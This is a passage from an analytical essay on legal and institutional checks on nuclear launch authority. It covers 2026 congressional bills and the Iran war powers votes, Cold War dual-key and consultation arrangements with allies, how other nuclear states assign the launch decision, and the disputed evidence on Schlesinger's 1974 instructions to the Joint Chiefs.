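The House bill handles retaliation better, because it makes exceptions for a response to nuclear attack and for launch on warning. But its launch-on-warning exception applies when early warning systems have detected "a missile" on course for the territory of the United States or an ally, and the missile need not be nuclear. In a war with Iran, one conventional missile aimed at an American base in Turkey, a NATO member, could suspend the certification requirement, and the bill does not limit the American response to the country that fired it. The bill counts only the NATO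 members, Japan, South Korea and Australia as allies, while S. 192 uses the list in the arms export law, which includes Israel.

A president could defeat certification without a clever reading of the law, because he appoints the officials who certify. If a secretary refused to sign, the president could dismiss him, turn to the deputy, who would ordinarily become acting secretary, and continue until someone signed. Richard Nixon did much the same in October 1973, when he wanted to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than carry out the order, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line complied.

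Betts and Waxman's scheme would require the president to overcome two such officials, which would take longer and attract more attention. The delay is probably certification's greatest benefit. A president in a rage at midnight might find the attorney general unwilling and have no replacement until morning, though one who had planned the strike for weeks would have had time to appoint people who agreed with him.

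S. 192 does not have this weakness, since a president cannot dismiss Congress. He would have to defy the statute openly or find lawyers to say that it could not bind him. The government has already paid for the missiles and crews, so a launch would cost almost nothing extra. The spending ban would then matter more as a legal basis for officers to refuse an order than as a way to cut off money. David Sirota, a journalist who argues for the bill, responds in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* to the objection that Trump ignores laws. He says the ban also appears to empower military leaders to reject a first-strike order that comes without proof of congressional authorization.

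He is right that the statute would make refusal easier. An officer today has to judge necessity and proportionality in a few minutes. Under S. 192 he would only need to know whether Congress had authorized a strike, which is public record. The weak point is the claim that the United States had already suffered a nuclear attack, which only the secretary and the chairman could confirm. The crews would have to take it on trust.

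Neither bill changes the launch procedure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the secretary would send his certificate to congressional leaders, not to the war room or the crews. Orders with and without a certificate would carry the same codes, and the launch centers would authenticate them in the same way. Congress could require a separate code, held by the certifying officials, before the message was valid. That would turn a legal duty into a technical control, which a president could not bypass merely by asserting that the law was void. It would also create a new way for the system to fail under attack, unless the code were needed only for first use and the system could reliably distinguish first use from retaliation.

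### What Congress did about Iran in 2026

The war with Iran has shown how a president responds when Congress votes against his use of force, but not yet how he responds when Congress limits his use of nuclear weapons. Under the 1973 War Powers Resolution, he had to withdraw forces after 60 days if Congress had not authorized the war. That deadline passed on 1 May, CBS News reported, but the administration argued that a ceasefire in early April had stopped the 60-day count.

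On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 to direct the president to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran. Four Republicans joined every Democrat. The Senate agreed on 23 June, 50 to 48. It was the first time such a measure on the war had passed both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*.

The measure was a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but do not send to the president. The 1973 resolution provides for ending hostilities this way so that a president cannot veto Congress's attempt to stop his war. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress cannot change legal duties through a measure that never goes to the president. States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026) cites the ruling, but also reports that the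 sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, insisted the vote was binding. *House votes to limit Trump's Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke* (DeChalus, Ferris and Kim, 2026) had earlier reported a Democratic aide's view that the courts would have to work this out. The White House said the resolution had "no significance," according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

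A joint resolution would have had the force of law, but it needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. At June's turnout, an override would have taken 282 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate, which was 67 and 16 more than opponents of the war had. Congress could pass a measure that the president was free to ignore, or attempt one that he could veto. S. 192 and H.R. 3564 would face the same veto unless a president was willing to limit his own power.

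Even that level of opposition did not last. The Senate failed to advance a similar measure the day after its vote. *House rebukes Trump in vote to restrict his Iran war powers* (Kim, Main and Rimmer, 2026) reported that the ceasefire then collapsed, and that on 23 July the House passed another concurrent resolution, 214 to 208, while a Senate effort failed, 47 to 49. Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue* reported that Meeks had filed a resolution requiring Speaker Mike Johnson to go to court, and that a coalition of groups had urged Congress to sue.

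In September the House passed a third measure to limit Trump's power to strike Iran, with support from seven Republicans (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*, 2026), but the Senate again failed to act. NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, then asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, 2026). American judges have usually avoided deciding such cases, often by ruling that the plaintiffs lack standing or that the dispute belongs to the elected branches.

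Congress took 115 days from the first strikes to pass its first resolution through both chambers, and the war continued afterward. A vote after a nuclear strike would come too late, so a limit would have to be in force beforehand. But the response to the June votes suggests that an administration might not comply with such a limit. Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, point out that Congress cannot enforce a statute against an executive that disobeys. It has to rely on its control of funding, oversight and, as a last resort, impeachment.

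### The campaign against a nuclear strike

In the autumn, concern shifted from the war to how Trump might end it. On 30 October more than 200 civil society groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* reproduces their list of his threats, including a warning on 8 June that "we have the ultimate alternative, hopefully never to be used again." The groups acknowledged that he had said on 15 October that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but they did not trust a single denial after so many threats.

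They asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorize or condone nuclear use in Iran. Such a statement would have no more legal force than the June resolution, but it would give a hesitant officer evidence that Congress had not approved the strike.

Other warnings were more dramatic and harder to check. In early November the commentator Tucker Carlson, a former Trump ally, claimed that the administration had quietly rewritten nuclear doctrine to make first use easier and that a decision on striking Iran might be days away. He cited unnamed contacts, and the published account included no documents to support the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Admin Rewrote Nuclear Doctrine To Make First Use Easier*. There is better evidence for a narrower change. Elbridge Colby, the Defense Department's undersecretary for policy, said in written testimony for a September Senate hearing that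 the Pentagon was "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president, according to Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*. More options would give the president more plans to choose from but would not involve anyone else in the choice.

By December, opponents of the war had turned to withholding funding, the one power they could use without a two-thirds majority. The government's funding was due to run out on 11 December, and the Senate usually needs 60 votes to pass a funding bill, so a united minority can block one. On 1 December, the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026) announced a proposal to amend that bill to ban spending on the war. Truthout's *Democrats Unveil Language to Cut Off Funding for "Offensive" Strikes on Iran* reported that the ban would cover offensive operations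 and the naval blockade. Democrats disagreed about how hard to push, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, hesitated to use the funding bill this way. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said his side was looking at the text.

The amendment's ban on offensive operations would cover a nuclear first strike on Iran, although the amendment is not about nuclear weapons. But the strike might also fall under an exception. Fakti's *Senate Democrats Seek to Halt Funding for War with Iran* (2026) lists responses to attacks on the United States or on its service members abroad among the permitted uses of force. Iranian forces had already killed American service members in this war, so the president could describe his next strike as a response.

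## Second keys and consultation rights: allied governments and other nuclear states

Starting in the late 1950s, the United States supplied allies with missiles and bombs that the allies' own forces would launch. To use one, a president needed the cooperation of people who took their orders from another government. A president can dismiss a defense secretary who refuses to certify an order, but not a British air force officer. Allies that only hosted American forces did not have this check, and the most they could get was a promise that the president would consult them.

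### Two keys for a Thor missile

On 22 February 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with Thor missiles, which had a range of 1,500 miles and carried a 1.44-megaton warhead. By April 1960 sixty of them stood at Royal Air Force sites. The agreement made launching them "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments" and kept the warheads in "full United States ownership, custody and control" (FCDO, 1958). Two days after the signing, Defence Minister Duncan Sandys told the House of Commons that a launch would need a "joint positive decision" (Hansard, 1958). Some members were skeptical because an American officer in Washington had suggested that the United States had operational control, and in March a junior minister had to repeat that control was joint (Hansard, 1958).

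British ministers wanted the second key partly for show. Under attack from the Labour opposition over American nuclear operations in Britain, the ministers asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control." *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes an arrangement that gave Britain more than the appearance of control. RAF crews operated the missiles, and American officers had charge of the warheads. The order to fire would have come separately from the US Strategic Air Command and the Air Ministry in London. The crew would have checked the target data, raised the missile and loaded its fuel, all in about fifteen minutes. Then, once authenticated codes had arrived, an RAF officer would have turned a key to start the launch and an American officer would have turned another to arm the warhead. *Time* described newspaper photographs,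 meant to reassure the public, of an American major with the keys around his neck and a switch marked "War and Peace."

The missile could not launch unless the British officer turned his key. Without the American's key, the crew could at most have launched a missile whose warhead would not explode.

The British key was harder to bypass than the American one. Only one American took part in each launch, surrounded by an RAF crew, and the Thors never received permissive action links. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault on every missile, but another launch officer recalled that finding ways past the dual keys was "a game we all played." Twigge and Scott think a British crew could just possibly have armed a missile without American consent. They call the reverse "virtually inconceivable," since the Americans would have had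 to take over the site.

American control of the warheads weakened in 1960, when the two governments decided to keep them mounted on the missiles. With its warhead stored separately, a Thor would have needed 24 to 57 hours to get ready, and British intelligence expected perhaps 24 hours' warning of an attack. A correspondent named Anderson, presumably the senator who then chaired the Joint Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Christian Herter that a firing key was now the only real American control. He added that the British, who held the other key, could equally claim exclusive custody.

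### What Italy asked for

The United States also placed thirty Jupiter missiles in Italy and fifteen in Turkey. Allied crews and American warhead custodians shared these too, but the Jupiters came under NATO's supreme commander, an American general, while the Thors came under the two national governments.

Italy accepted American nuclear weapons in the 1950s without asking when or how the Americans might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. By 1961, in talks about storing other weapons on its territory, it asked how many there would be and wanted the same right to consent to their use that it already had for the Jupiter missiles.

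In a telegram of 27 July 1961, the State Department told the embassy in Rome to resist Italy's request. It reasoned that other allies might learn of the concession, demand it too, and then ask for physical controls to make it effective, which could slow NATO's response in an emergency. Ambassador Reinhardt disagreed. In a September cable to the U.S. State Department (1961), he pointed out that the Italians had let the Americans keep nuclear weapons at the Aviano air base without even informal approval, and that refusing them now was making them suspicious. He added that they could retaliate by limiting storage space. He thought the request was legitimate, but he suggested offering "consultation" instead of "agreement," which General Lauris Norstad, the supreme commander, also favored.

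The United States promised Italy more than consultation. Under an exchange of notes of 13 January 1962, reproduced in the U.S. Embassy in Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962), the decision to use American weapons stored in Italy would be taken "only in agreement with" both governments. Each would give its agreement "in the light of circumstances at the time" and with regard to its duty to defend its allies. But the notes gave Italy no key or code, and under the companion agreement Italy's duties were to guard the storage sites from outside and to transport the weapons. An Italian crew could still decline to fire a weapon assigned to it, but Italy had no comparable way to stop an American squadron at Aviano.

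The arrangement for bombs on allied aircraft fell somewhere between the one for the Thors and this consent on paper. The ally supplied the aircraft and pilot, and the Americans kept the bomb and, later, the code to its lock. Either side could therefore keep the aircraft from delivering a nuclear weapon. In June 1959, the U.S. Department of Defense (1959) proposed a similar arrangement for American air defense weapons on British interceptors, to be used under conditions that both governments would approve.

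### Promises to consult

In December 1950 Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington, alarmed by Truman's remark that the use of nuclear weapons in Korea was under consideration. Truman promised to consult London before any use of the bomb, unless the United States was under attack. He refused to put this in writing, saying that a worthless promise "wasn't made any better by writing it down." The National Security Archive (2005) reports that Truman's advisers then tried to withdraw the promise, but the British refused to accept a change in the record of the meeting. The public communiqué committed the president only to keep Britain "informed."

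Britain had more leverage over the American bombers on its own airfields. In January 1952 the two governments announced that the use of these bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision," but added "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time." American officials regarded the qualification as essential. In 1953 Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden asked the new Eisenhower administration to renew Truman's personal promise as well, but it refused.

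In 1958 Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean, a British intelligence official, turned the formula into a procedure. Their report kept the qualification about circumstances (U.S. and UK governments, 1958). If there was time, the president and prime minister would decide by telephone. If radar showed an attack already on its way, commanders could send the bombers to a fixed line, which the bombers would not cross without a further order. The British wanted freedom of action too, and *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal*, an aide-mémoire from the same year, placed the RAF's medium bombers under "sole control" of the British government. In 1961 Britain had the understanding amended so that joint decisions did not cover its bombers when they carried British weapons.

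In 1960, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted a joint decision on any missile that an American submarine launched within 100 miles of Britain. Eisenhower agreed to seek consent only for launches inside British territorial waters. For launches elsewhere, he promised to take "every possible step to consult."

Canada received the same "joint decision" formula in 1952, including the reference to circumstances. In 1965 President Johnson and Prime Minister Lester Pearson approved a more specific arrangement for air defense, under which the two leaders would consult before declaring the highest state of alert. That alert would allow the commander of the joint US-Canadian air defenses to use nuclear weapons, but in undefined "emergency circumstances" he could use them on his own. Canadian officials pressed for the agreement after learning that the US Air Force had already moved nuclear weapons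 for its interceptors to Goose Bay, in Labrador.

West Germany had far more American weapons on its soil than Britain did but less say over their use. In late 1967 it asked that any limited use of them require its consent. In September 1968 Johnson and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger exchanged letters that required Washington to consult Bonn about such "selective" use. The Germans had no say over a general release of nuclear weapons in an all-out war.

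Washington kept these understandings secret even from allies who had similar ones. The British and the Germans were not supposed to know about each other's, and the State Department was dismayed in 1969 to learn that the German defense minister, Helmut Schmidt, had told his British counterpart. When the Netherlands stored American depth bombs in Britain, Johnson agreed that their release would need a joint British-American decision, but the Dutch were not to be told of the basic understanding. Officials feared that one ally after another would ask for a veto. In the Athens Guidelines of 1962, they openly promised NATO's members to consult on nuclear use anywhere in the world "if time permits."

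The American papers are unusually frank about motive because the officials who wrote them did not expect the allies to read them. One official wrote in 1958 that "we can accept no limitation upon United States freedom of action." The papers are good evidence of what each government wanted and how hard it bargained over particular words, but they cannot show whether a president with ten minutes to decide would have consulted an ally. Much of the German correspondence was still classified in 2005, and the terms now in force, if any, are secret.

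### October 1962 and the cost of refusing

The Cuban missile crisis gives some idea of how the promises worked under pressure. On 26 October, Kennedy told Macmillan that he would speak to him by phone "before we do anything of a drastic nature." Secretary of State Dean Rusk had also promised to consult Britain, France and West Germany before any decision. Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that Kennedy's assurance "does not mean that we shall be consulted," since the president would call only after he had made up his mind. Caccia warned that if Macmillan then asked for more time, Kennedy would conclude that Britain wanted "to chicken out," which would do lasting damage to relations. The British chiefs of staff also expected "information rather than consultation."

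Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and missiles, raised 59 of the 60 Thors to fifteen minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. Dual control applied to the final step, which neither government ordered. Nobody has tested a dual-key veto in war, so the evidence that one would have held comes from engineering, procedure and crews' recollections.

The owner of the weapons could also remove a second key by withdrawing the weapons. Kennedy secretly agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey and Italy. According to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Turkey's defense minister objected that this would hurt confidence in the United States, but Washington removed the missiles anyway. Hansard records that either party could end the Thor arrangement with Britain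 after five years, and British ministers had already decided in July 1962 to give up the missiles.

| Arrangement | What the ally physically controlled | If the ally refused |
|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain | Missile, crew and launch key | The missile stayed on its pad |
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey | Missile and crew | The Americans had warheads but no crew to fire the missile |
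| American bombs on allied aircraft | Aircraft and pilot | That aircraft did not fly the mission |
| American bombers at British bases | The land and its surroundings | American crews could still take off, in breach of the understanding |
| American-manned weapons in West Germany | The land and its surroundings | The president could go ahead after consulting, or without it |

The president could dismiss neither the West German chancellor nor Macmillan, so protection from dismissal does not explain the difference between them. Britain had its own officers at the controls of the Thors. This also made refusing easier, because an RAF officer without an order from London only had to leave his key unturned. An ally with a right to be consulted had to object aloud, within minutes, to the country that guaranteed its defense. Caccia advised, in effect, that doing so would harm Britain too much.

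Even the British key covered only sixty missiles, and the United States had an estimated 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union. Macmillan could have kept the Thors out of an American attack, but the attack could have gone ahead without them. A foreign government with a key to some of a country's AI chips would face the same problem if that country had plenty of other chips.

### How other nuclear states assign the decision

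None of the other nuclear states considered here gives a foreign government a key to its weapons, and their domestic rules for deciding to use them vary.

In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize nuclear use. The prime minister also writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The crews need no code from shore to launch, so the rule depends on their discipline. It also depended on military discipline in 1962, when Cross had delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions. A prime minister's own party or the Commons can remove him much more easily than Congress can remove a president, but almost certainly not in the time a launch takes.

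In France, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, without needing the agreement of the prime minister or parliament. Under a 1996 decree, the chief of the defense staff sees that the order is carried out. Russian doctrine also gives the decision to the president. The defense minister and the chief of the general staff, both appointed by the president, have nuclear briefcases too, and outside specialists disagree about whether one of them must act before an order is valid.

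India announced in January 2003 that a Political Council chaired by the prime minister was "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons." The announcement did not specify whether the other members could outvote him. By most outside accounts, India for years kept many warheads apart from their missiles, with civilian scientists holding the nuclear components, much as the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission once did. That practice is harder to maintain with missiles that are sealed in canisters or carried on submarines.

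Pakistan's formal rule goes furthest toward a collective decision. The prime minister chairs a National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, and Pakistani officials have described it as deciding by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. In practice the army dominates. Its officers run the secretariat that manages the weapons, and a constitutional amendment of November 2025 gave the army chief the right to recommend who commands the nuclear forces. The prime minister's power to dismiss an army chief is also less secure than the formal rules suggest. In October 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif tried to dismiss General Pervez Musharraf, and the army removed Sharif instead. Musharraf's government set up the National Command Authority four months later.

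## Schlesinger's instructions in 1974: what the sources show

No one in the American government holds a key like the one a British officer held at a Thor site. But according to a story that has circulated for some fifty years, one defense secretary briefly gave himself a similar power. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on orders from the White House.

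Schlesinger, an economist and nuclear strategist, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1971 to 1973, a few years after it gave up its last weapons. He then ran the Central Intelligence Agency for a few months before becoming Secretary of Defense in July 1973. By then Nixon was losing his hold on office because of Watergate, the scandal over a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters and Nixon's part in covering it up. Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974.

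The story has three versions. In the most dramatic, Schlesinger restricted orders to launch nuclear weapons. In another, he restricted the movement of troops, whom Nixon might have used to stay in power. In the mildest, he only made sure that no order reached the forces without passing through his office. Writers often blur the three, though some are much better supported than others.

### The newspaper reports of August 1974

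The story became public on 22 August 1974, when *The Washington Post* reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had "kept a close watch" for orders to military units outside the normal chain of command. In an essay for The Daily Beast (Troy (2017), *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*), the historian Gil Troy quotes the report and argues that the story is true.

*The New York Times* followed on 25 August with a front-page article, which TIME has since quoted. An unnamed senior Pentagon official told the paper that Schlesinger had begun to worry that Nixon or one of his aides might contact military units directly and order them to block the "constitutional process," though the official called the concern hypothetical. Schlesinger told reporters he had made sure that nobody would be in doubt about "the proper constitutional and legislated chain of command," and that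 no doubt had ever arisen.

This statement commits him to very little. Orders normally pass through the secretary of defense, and he could have protected that arrangement just by reminding the chiefs of it. The passages that later writers quote from the two newspapers mention neither nuclear weapons nor Kissinger.

The reports also had fewer sources than they seemed to. President Gerald Ford soon discovered that Schlesinger had started them himself in remarks at a press luncheon, according to *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the official history by the historians of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The unnamed official in the *Times* was therefore probably Schlesinger or someone who had heard the story from him.

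### Ford's anger

Ford, who had been president for two weeks and was trying to calm the country, asked General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether the reports were true. According to The Daily Beast, Brown told him that there had been no alert and that headquarters had "no recorded messages" from Schlesinger's office. This answer did not rule out a spoken request, which would have produced no recorded message.

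In his memoirs Ford called Schlesinger's behavior "inexcusable." He thought Schlesinger had stabbed the armed forces "in the back" by suggesting that commanders might break the law during a crisis. His complaint there was about the slur on the military, and he did not accuse Schlesinger of having blocked a president's orders. The OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, the conclusion to the same history, gives a second reason, which is that Ford saw Schlesinger as undermining presidential authority.

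Ford later claimed that he had considered removing Schlesinger at that point but kept him for continuity at the Pentagon. Schlesinger recalled that he never discussed the matter with Ford.

### Hersh's account in 1983

Nine years later the investigative reporter Seymour Hersh gave a much fuller version in *The Atlantic Monthly*. UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983) summarized it when it appeared. Hersh wrote that about two weeks before the resignation, Schlesinger called in Brown, who had just become chairman, and asked for a commitment that none of the chiefs would respond to a White House order to use military force without immediately informing Schlesinger.

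Brown relayed this to the other chiefs. One of them, whom Hersh did not name, remembered that they sat looking at their fingernails to avoid looking at each other. If they reached any consensus, he said, it was that Schlesinger "was coming unglued."

According to Hersh, Schlesinger was mostly worried about the Marines. He distrusted their commandant, General Robert Cushman, a friend of Nixon's since the 1950s. As deputy director of the CIA, Cushman had ordered agency support for illegal operations that involved members of the "plumbers," a secret White House team. Schlesinger learned that Cushman's Marines were by far the strongest force around Washington, and he found out how quickly the Army's 82nd Airborne Division could arrive from North Carolina in case he needed a counterweight. Cushman laughed and said "Oh God" when UPI reached him by telephone.

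Nuclear weapons come up in Hersh's account when Joseph Laitin, a government spokesman, calls Schlesinger in the spring of 1974. Laitin asked whether the president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons without his defense secretary knowing, and whose orders the forces would obey if Nixon refused to leave office. Blaine Taylor's article for Warfare History Network repeats Laitin's later explanation that he called because a wild-eyed man had just knocked him down near the White House situation room, and he recognized the man as Nixon when Secret Service agents ran past in pursuit. Schlesinger hung up without answering. The call is evidence that Laitin raised the nuclear danger with Schlesinger, but not that Schlesinger acted on it.

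Taylor also quotes Admiral James Holloway, who had recently become head of the Navy and was one of the chiefs Brown briefed. Holloway recalled that Brown's hands shook as he read from his notes. Hersh describes a promise by the chiefs to inform Schlesinger, but Holloway remembered a proposal that nobody would execute any order unless all the chiefs agreed. He thought the proposal unnecessary, because five officers with about forty years' experience each would have handled "a screwy order from the President" sensibly. Taylor rarely gives sources for his quotations, and Holloway may have been Hersh's anonymous chief, in which case both accounts come from him.

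### Graff's officer in Bavaria

Journalist Garrett Graff's 2022 book *Watergate: A New History* states the nuclear version as fact. According to Axios' *First look*, Graff writes that Schlesinger sent word to military leaders that commanders should check with him or Kissinger before carrying out any nuclear launch order from the president. Graff acknowledged that nobody had found proof of this before, but he believed he now had it in the recollection of an officer who had served with a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria in August 1974. The officer asked not to be named because the orders had been classified.

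The officer's memory does not match the claim. He paraphrased the message he saw as "No troops shall be deployed unless co-signed by Dr. Henry Kissinger," with Schlesinger's name at the end. That instruction is about moving troops, and its only connection with nuclear weapons is that his unit had some. It also requires Kissinger's signature, whereas in Graff's text a commander could check with either Kissinger or Schlesinger.

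Schlesinger's strong dislike of Kissinger makes it less likely that he would have chosen him. In June 1974 Schlesinger told his staff to accept no guidance "under the sun" from the State Department and to report any that arrived. The secretary of state is also outside the military chain of command. A worried secretary of defense might have wanted Kissinger involved because he was also Nixon's national security adviser, but Kissinger has no role in Schlesinger's own recollections or in Hersh's account, as later writers summarize it.

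One person's memory, 48 years later, of a single message would be weak evidence even if the wording fitted. If Schlesinger sent such a message to units in Germany, many headquarters would have received it, and someone should eventually find a copy.

### The Defense Department's historians

The department's historians have become more confident in the story. Poole (2015), in *The Decline of Détente*, wrote of "rumors", attributed them to press reports, and noted that Ford had received assurances that Schlesinger took no such measures. But the conclusion of the later official history credits Schlesinger with ensuring that Nixon "did not give the military improper orders" in his final days. It also describes a "scheme" under which Schlesinger would vet White House orders and might cancel them.

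The evidence for this comes from Schlesinger himself. The official history's account of the episode cites Ford's memoirs, Poole, and an interview with Schlesinger on 7 November 1991. In that interview he recalled instructing that any White House order that came in "other than through me" should go directly to him and was "not to be acted upon." He said he had wanted to protect the chain of command in unprecedented circumstances.

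Schlesinger's quoted account is narrower than the historians' summary of it. He described stopping orders that bypassed him, which does not cover an order that Nixon gave him in person. An instruction to the chiefs also could not have prevented Nixon from giving an improper order, and at most could have delayed the people who received it. The interview's context might clarify this, but the OSD Historical Office's *Defense Department and Other Government Officials Oral History Transcripts* lists four posted interviews with Schlesinger, the last from August 1991.

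The historians also worked from notebooks kept by Schlesinger's military assistants, Generals John Wickham and Robert Taylor. They cite Wickham's entries from August and September 1974 on the choice of a new Army chief of staff, but no entry by either man on the instructions. If Schlesinger had issued a formal order to commanders, his military assistant's notebook is one of the first places where a trace of it should appear. But an aide might well have left something so delicate out of his notes, or the historians might have seen an entry and not used it.

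### Kutler's case against the story

The fullest attack on the story is the History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, an unsigned essay written after Schlesinger's death in 2014. Its author is almost certainly Stanley Kutler, a leading historian of Watergate. TIME attributes the same argument to him in some of the same words, and Troy cites a 2014 essay by Kutler called "The Imaginings of James Schlesinger." The last sentence of the unsigned essay echoes that title.

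Kutler argues that everything known about the instructions came from Schlesinger, and that no document or other official has corroborated his account. He describes three messages to commanders in the United States and abroad. On 8 August Brown advised them to be more vigilant but urged them not to be eager to implement the order. The other two messages went out over Schlesinger's name on 9 August. One passed on Ford's thanks to the department for its "unswerving loyalty," and the other promised the new president its full support. Kutler considers these two messages boilerplate and finds no hint in them that anyone meant to prevent a coup.

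Kutler also asked officers what they had thought of Schlesinger's message. Admiral Thomas Moorer, Brown's predecessor as chairman, called it "ridiculous," since no officer could act outside the chain of command. General Bruce Palmer, who headed the Readiness Command in Florida, told him in 1987 that he had resented it as unnecessary and "insulting to our uniformed men and women." Palmer's adjutant thought it stated what soldiers did all their careers without prompting. A legal aide to Brown doubted that commanders would have obeyed extraordinary orders from Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, because they held him in contempt. By the first week of August, Kutler writes, Nixon was a broken man who had accepted that he would have to resign.

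Some of this evidence is strong. An instruction about troops should have reached a command like Palmer's, but he remembered only a bland message that annoyed him. His annoyance is a little odd if the message was boilerplate. A pledge of loyalty offends people when they think someone has doubted their loyalty, so the officers may have sensed what Schlesinger was worried about, but that doesn't show that he gave any order.

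Kutler is less convincing when he says that no other official supported Schlesinger. The anonymous chief and Holloway both remembered Brown bringing them the request, and since it embarrassed them both, they had no reason to invent it. Palmer and his adjutant would not have known about a private conversation among the chiefs. Kutler also says that apart from Schlesinger's remarks there is no evidence that Nixon's staff considered using troops. However, Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, which Taylor quotes, that on 2 August Haig told him the 82nd Airborne might have to be put around the White House to protect the president. Kissinger called this nonsense, and Haig agreed, saying he only wanted Kissinger to know what ideas people were discussing. So somebody near Nixon had at least talked about using troops.

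Troy answers the point about missing documents by asking who would have written such an order down. He also finds it easier to believe that Schlesinger risked his career to protect the country than that he risked his reputation on an invented story. The first argument explains why a conversation with Brown left no record, but not why there is no record of the written message to units in the field that Graff describes. The second holds only if Schlesinger either acted heroically or made the story up. He could have made a cautious request to Brown and later made it sound bolder to reporters.

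Brown's message of 8 August could be the most revealing of the documents, but Kutler explains it the least. He calls only the two later messages boilerplate, and he writes "whatever that meant" about Brown's request not to be eager. Brown may have wanted commanders to be watchful without doing anything that looked like an alert, which would fit his later assurance to Ford that there had been no alert. Or he may have been telling them to move slowly if a strange order arrived. The full text might show which he meant, but Kutler paraphrases it, and neither the official history nor the journalists who tell the story reproduce it.

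### How good the evidence is for each version

There is good evidence that Schlesinger asked the chiefs to watch for irregular White House orders. He implied it in public within weeks and described it in 1991, and at least one of the chiefs remembered the request. The chiefs' recollections matter most, because Brown briefed them before there was any press story for Schlesinger to embellish. Exactly what he asked for is uncertain, with accounts ranging from telling him about an order, to holding it until he had seen it, to acting only if all the chiefs agreed.

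There is fair evidence that Schlesinger made a request about troop movements, but only weak evidence of anything beyond that. Hersh reported that Schlesinger asked specifically about the use of military force, and Schlesinger later said he had feared having to bring in the Army to confront the Marines. Haig's remark to Kissinger makes that fear easier to understand. But the only evidence that an instruction reached units in the field is the memory of Graff's officer.

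The evidence for a separate instruction about nuclear orders is weak. Laitin raised the question, and TIME reports that Senator Alan Cranston warned Schlesinger about "a berserk President." Nixon had reportedly alarmed people by saying he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, 70 million people would be dead. These are reasons Schlesinger might have acted, but none of his quoted statements mentions nuclear weapons, and Graff's witness remembered a message about troops.

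The best argument for the dramatic version is that a request covering "any order from the White House" would, if taken literally, include a nuclear order. But Schlesinger would have had little time to stop one. Brown explained that a troop order would have to pass through a Pentagon command center, that he would know of it within two minutes, and that he could be in the secretary's office thirty seconds later. If launching land-based missiles took about five minutes in 1974, as in Blair's much later estimate, Schlesinger would have had about two and a half minutes to act. The officers in the war room would have kept preparing the launch during that time unless someone had told them to wait, and no source describes any instruction to them.

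Kissinger's role as an alternative check has the least support of all.

### What the episode would prove if it were true

If Schlesinger did tell the chiefs to send him any White House order that had not come through him, and to do nothing until he had seen it, he was partly guarding against unauthorized orders, which was his job. The *Times*'s source worried about "Nixon or one of his aides," and Schlesinger told a friend that he wanted to ensure "no idiot commander somewhere was misled." If Haig had telephoned a Marine colonel and claimed to speak for the president, the colonel would have had no valid order, and a rule that he must check with the Pentagon would have caught the problem.

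But Schlesinger had no clear legal basis for telling officers not to act on an authentic order from Nixon himself, and none at all for making them wait for the secretary of state. An officer who thought the order illegal could have refused it on his own responsibility, but Schlesinger's disapproval would not have made a lawful order illegal. Graff himself calls the instruction "extra-legal."

Nixon is not known to have given any order of the kind Schlesinger feared, so Brown never had to choose between the secretary and the president. The chiefs' reaction does not suggest that they would have followed Schlesinger without question, since at least one of them thought he had become unbalanced. Holloway trusted the chiefs to deal with a bad order themselves. If he was right, Schlesinger's instruction would have added little.

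Nixon could also have replaced Schlesinger if he had learned of the request. The department's historians write that the deputy secretary, William Clements, got along far better with Nixon than with Schlesinger, so Nixon might have gained a more cooperative secretary. The check could work against a sustained effort only while the president did not know about it.

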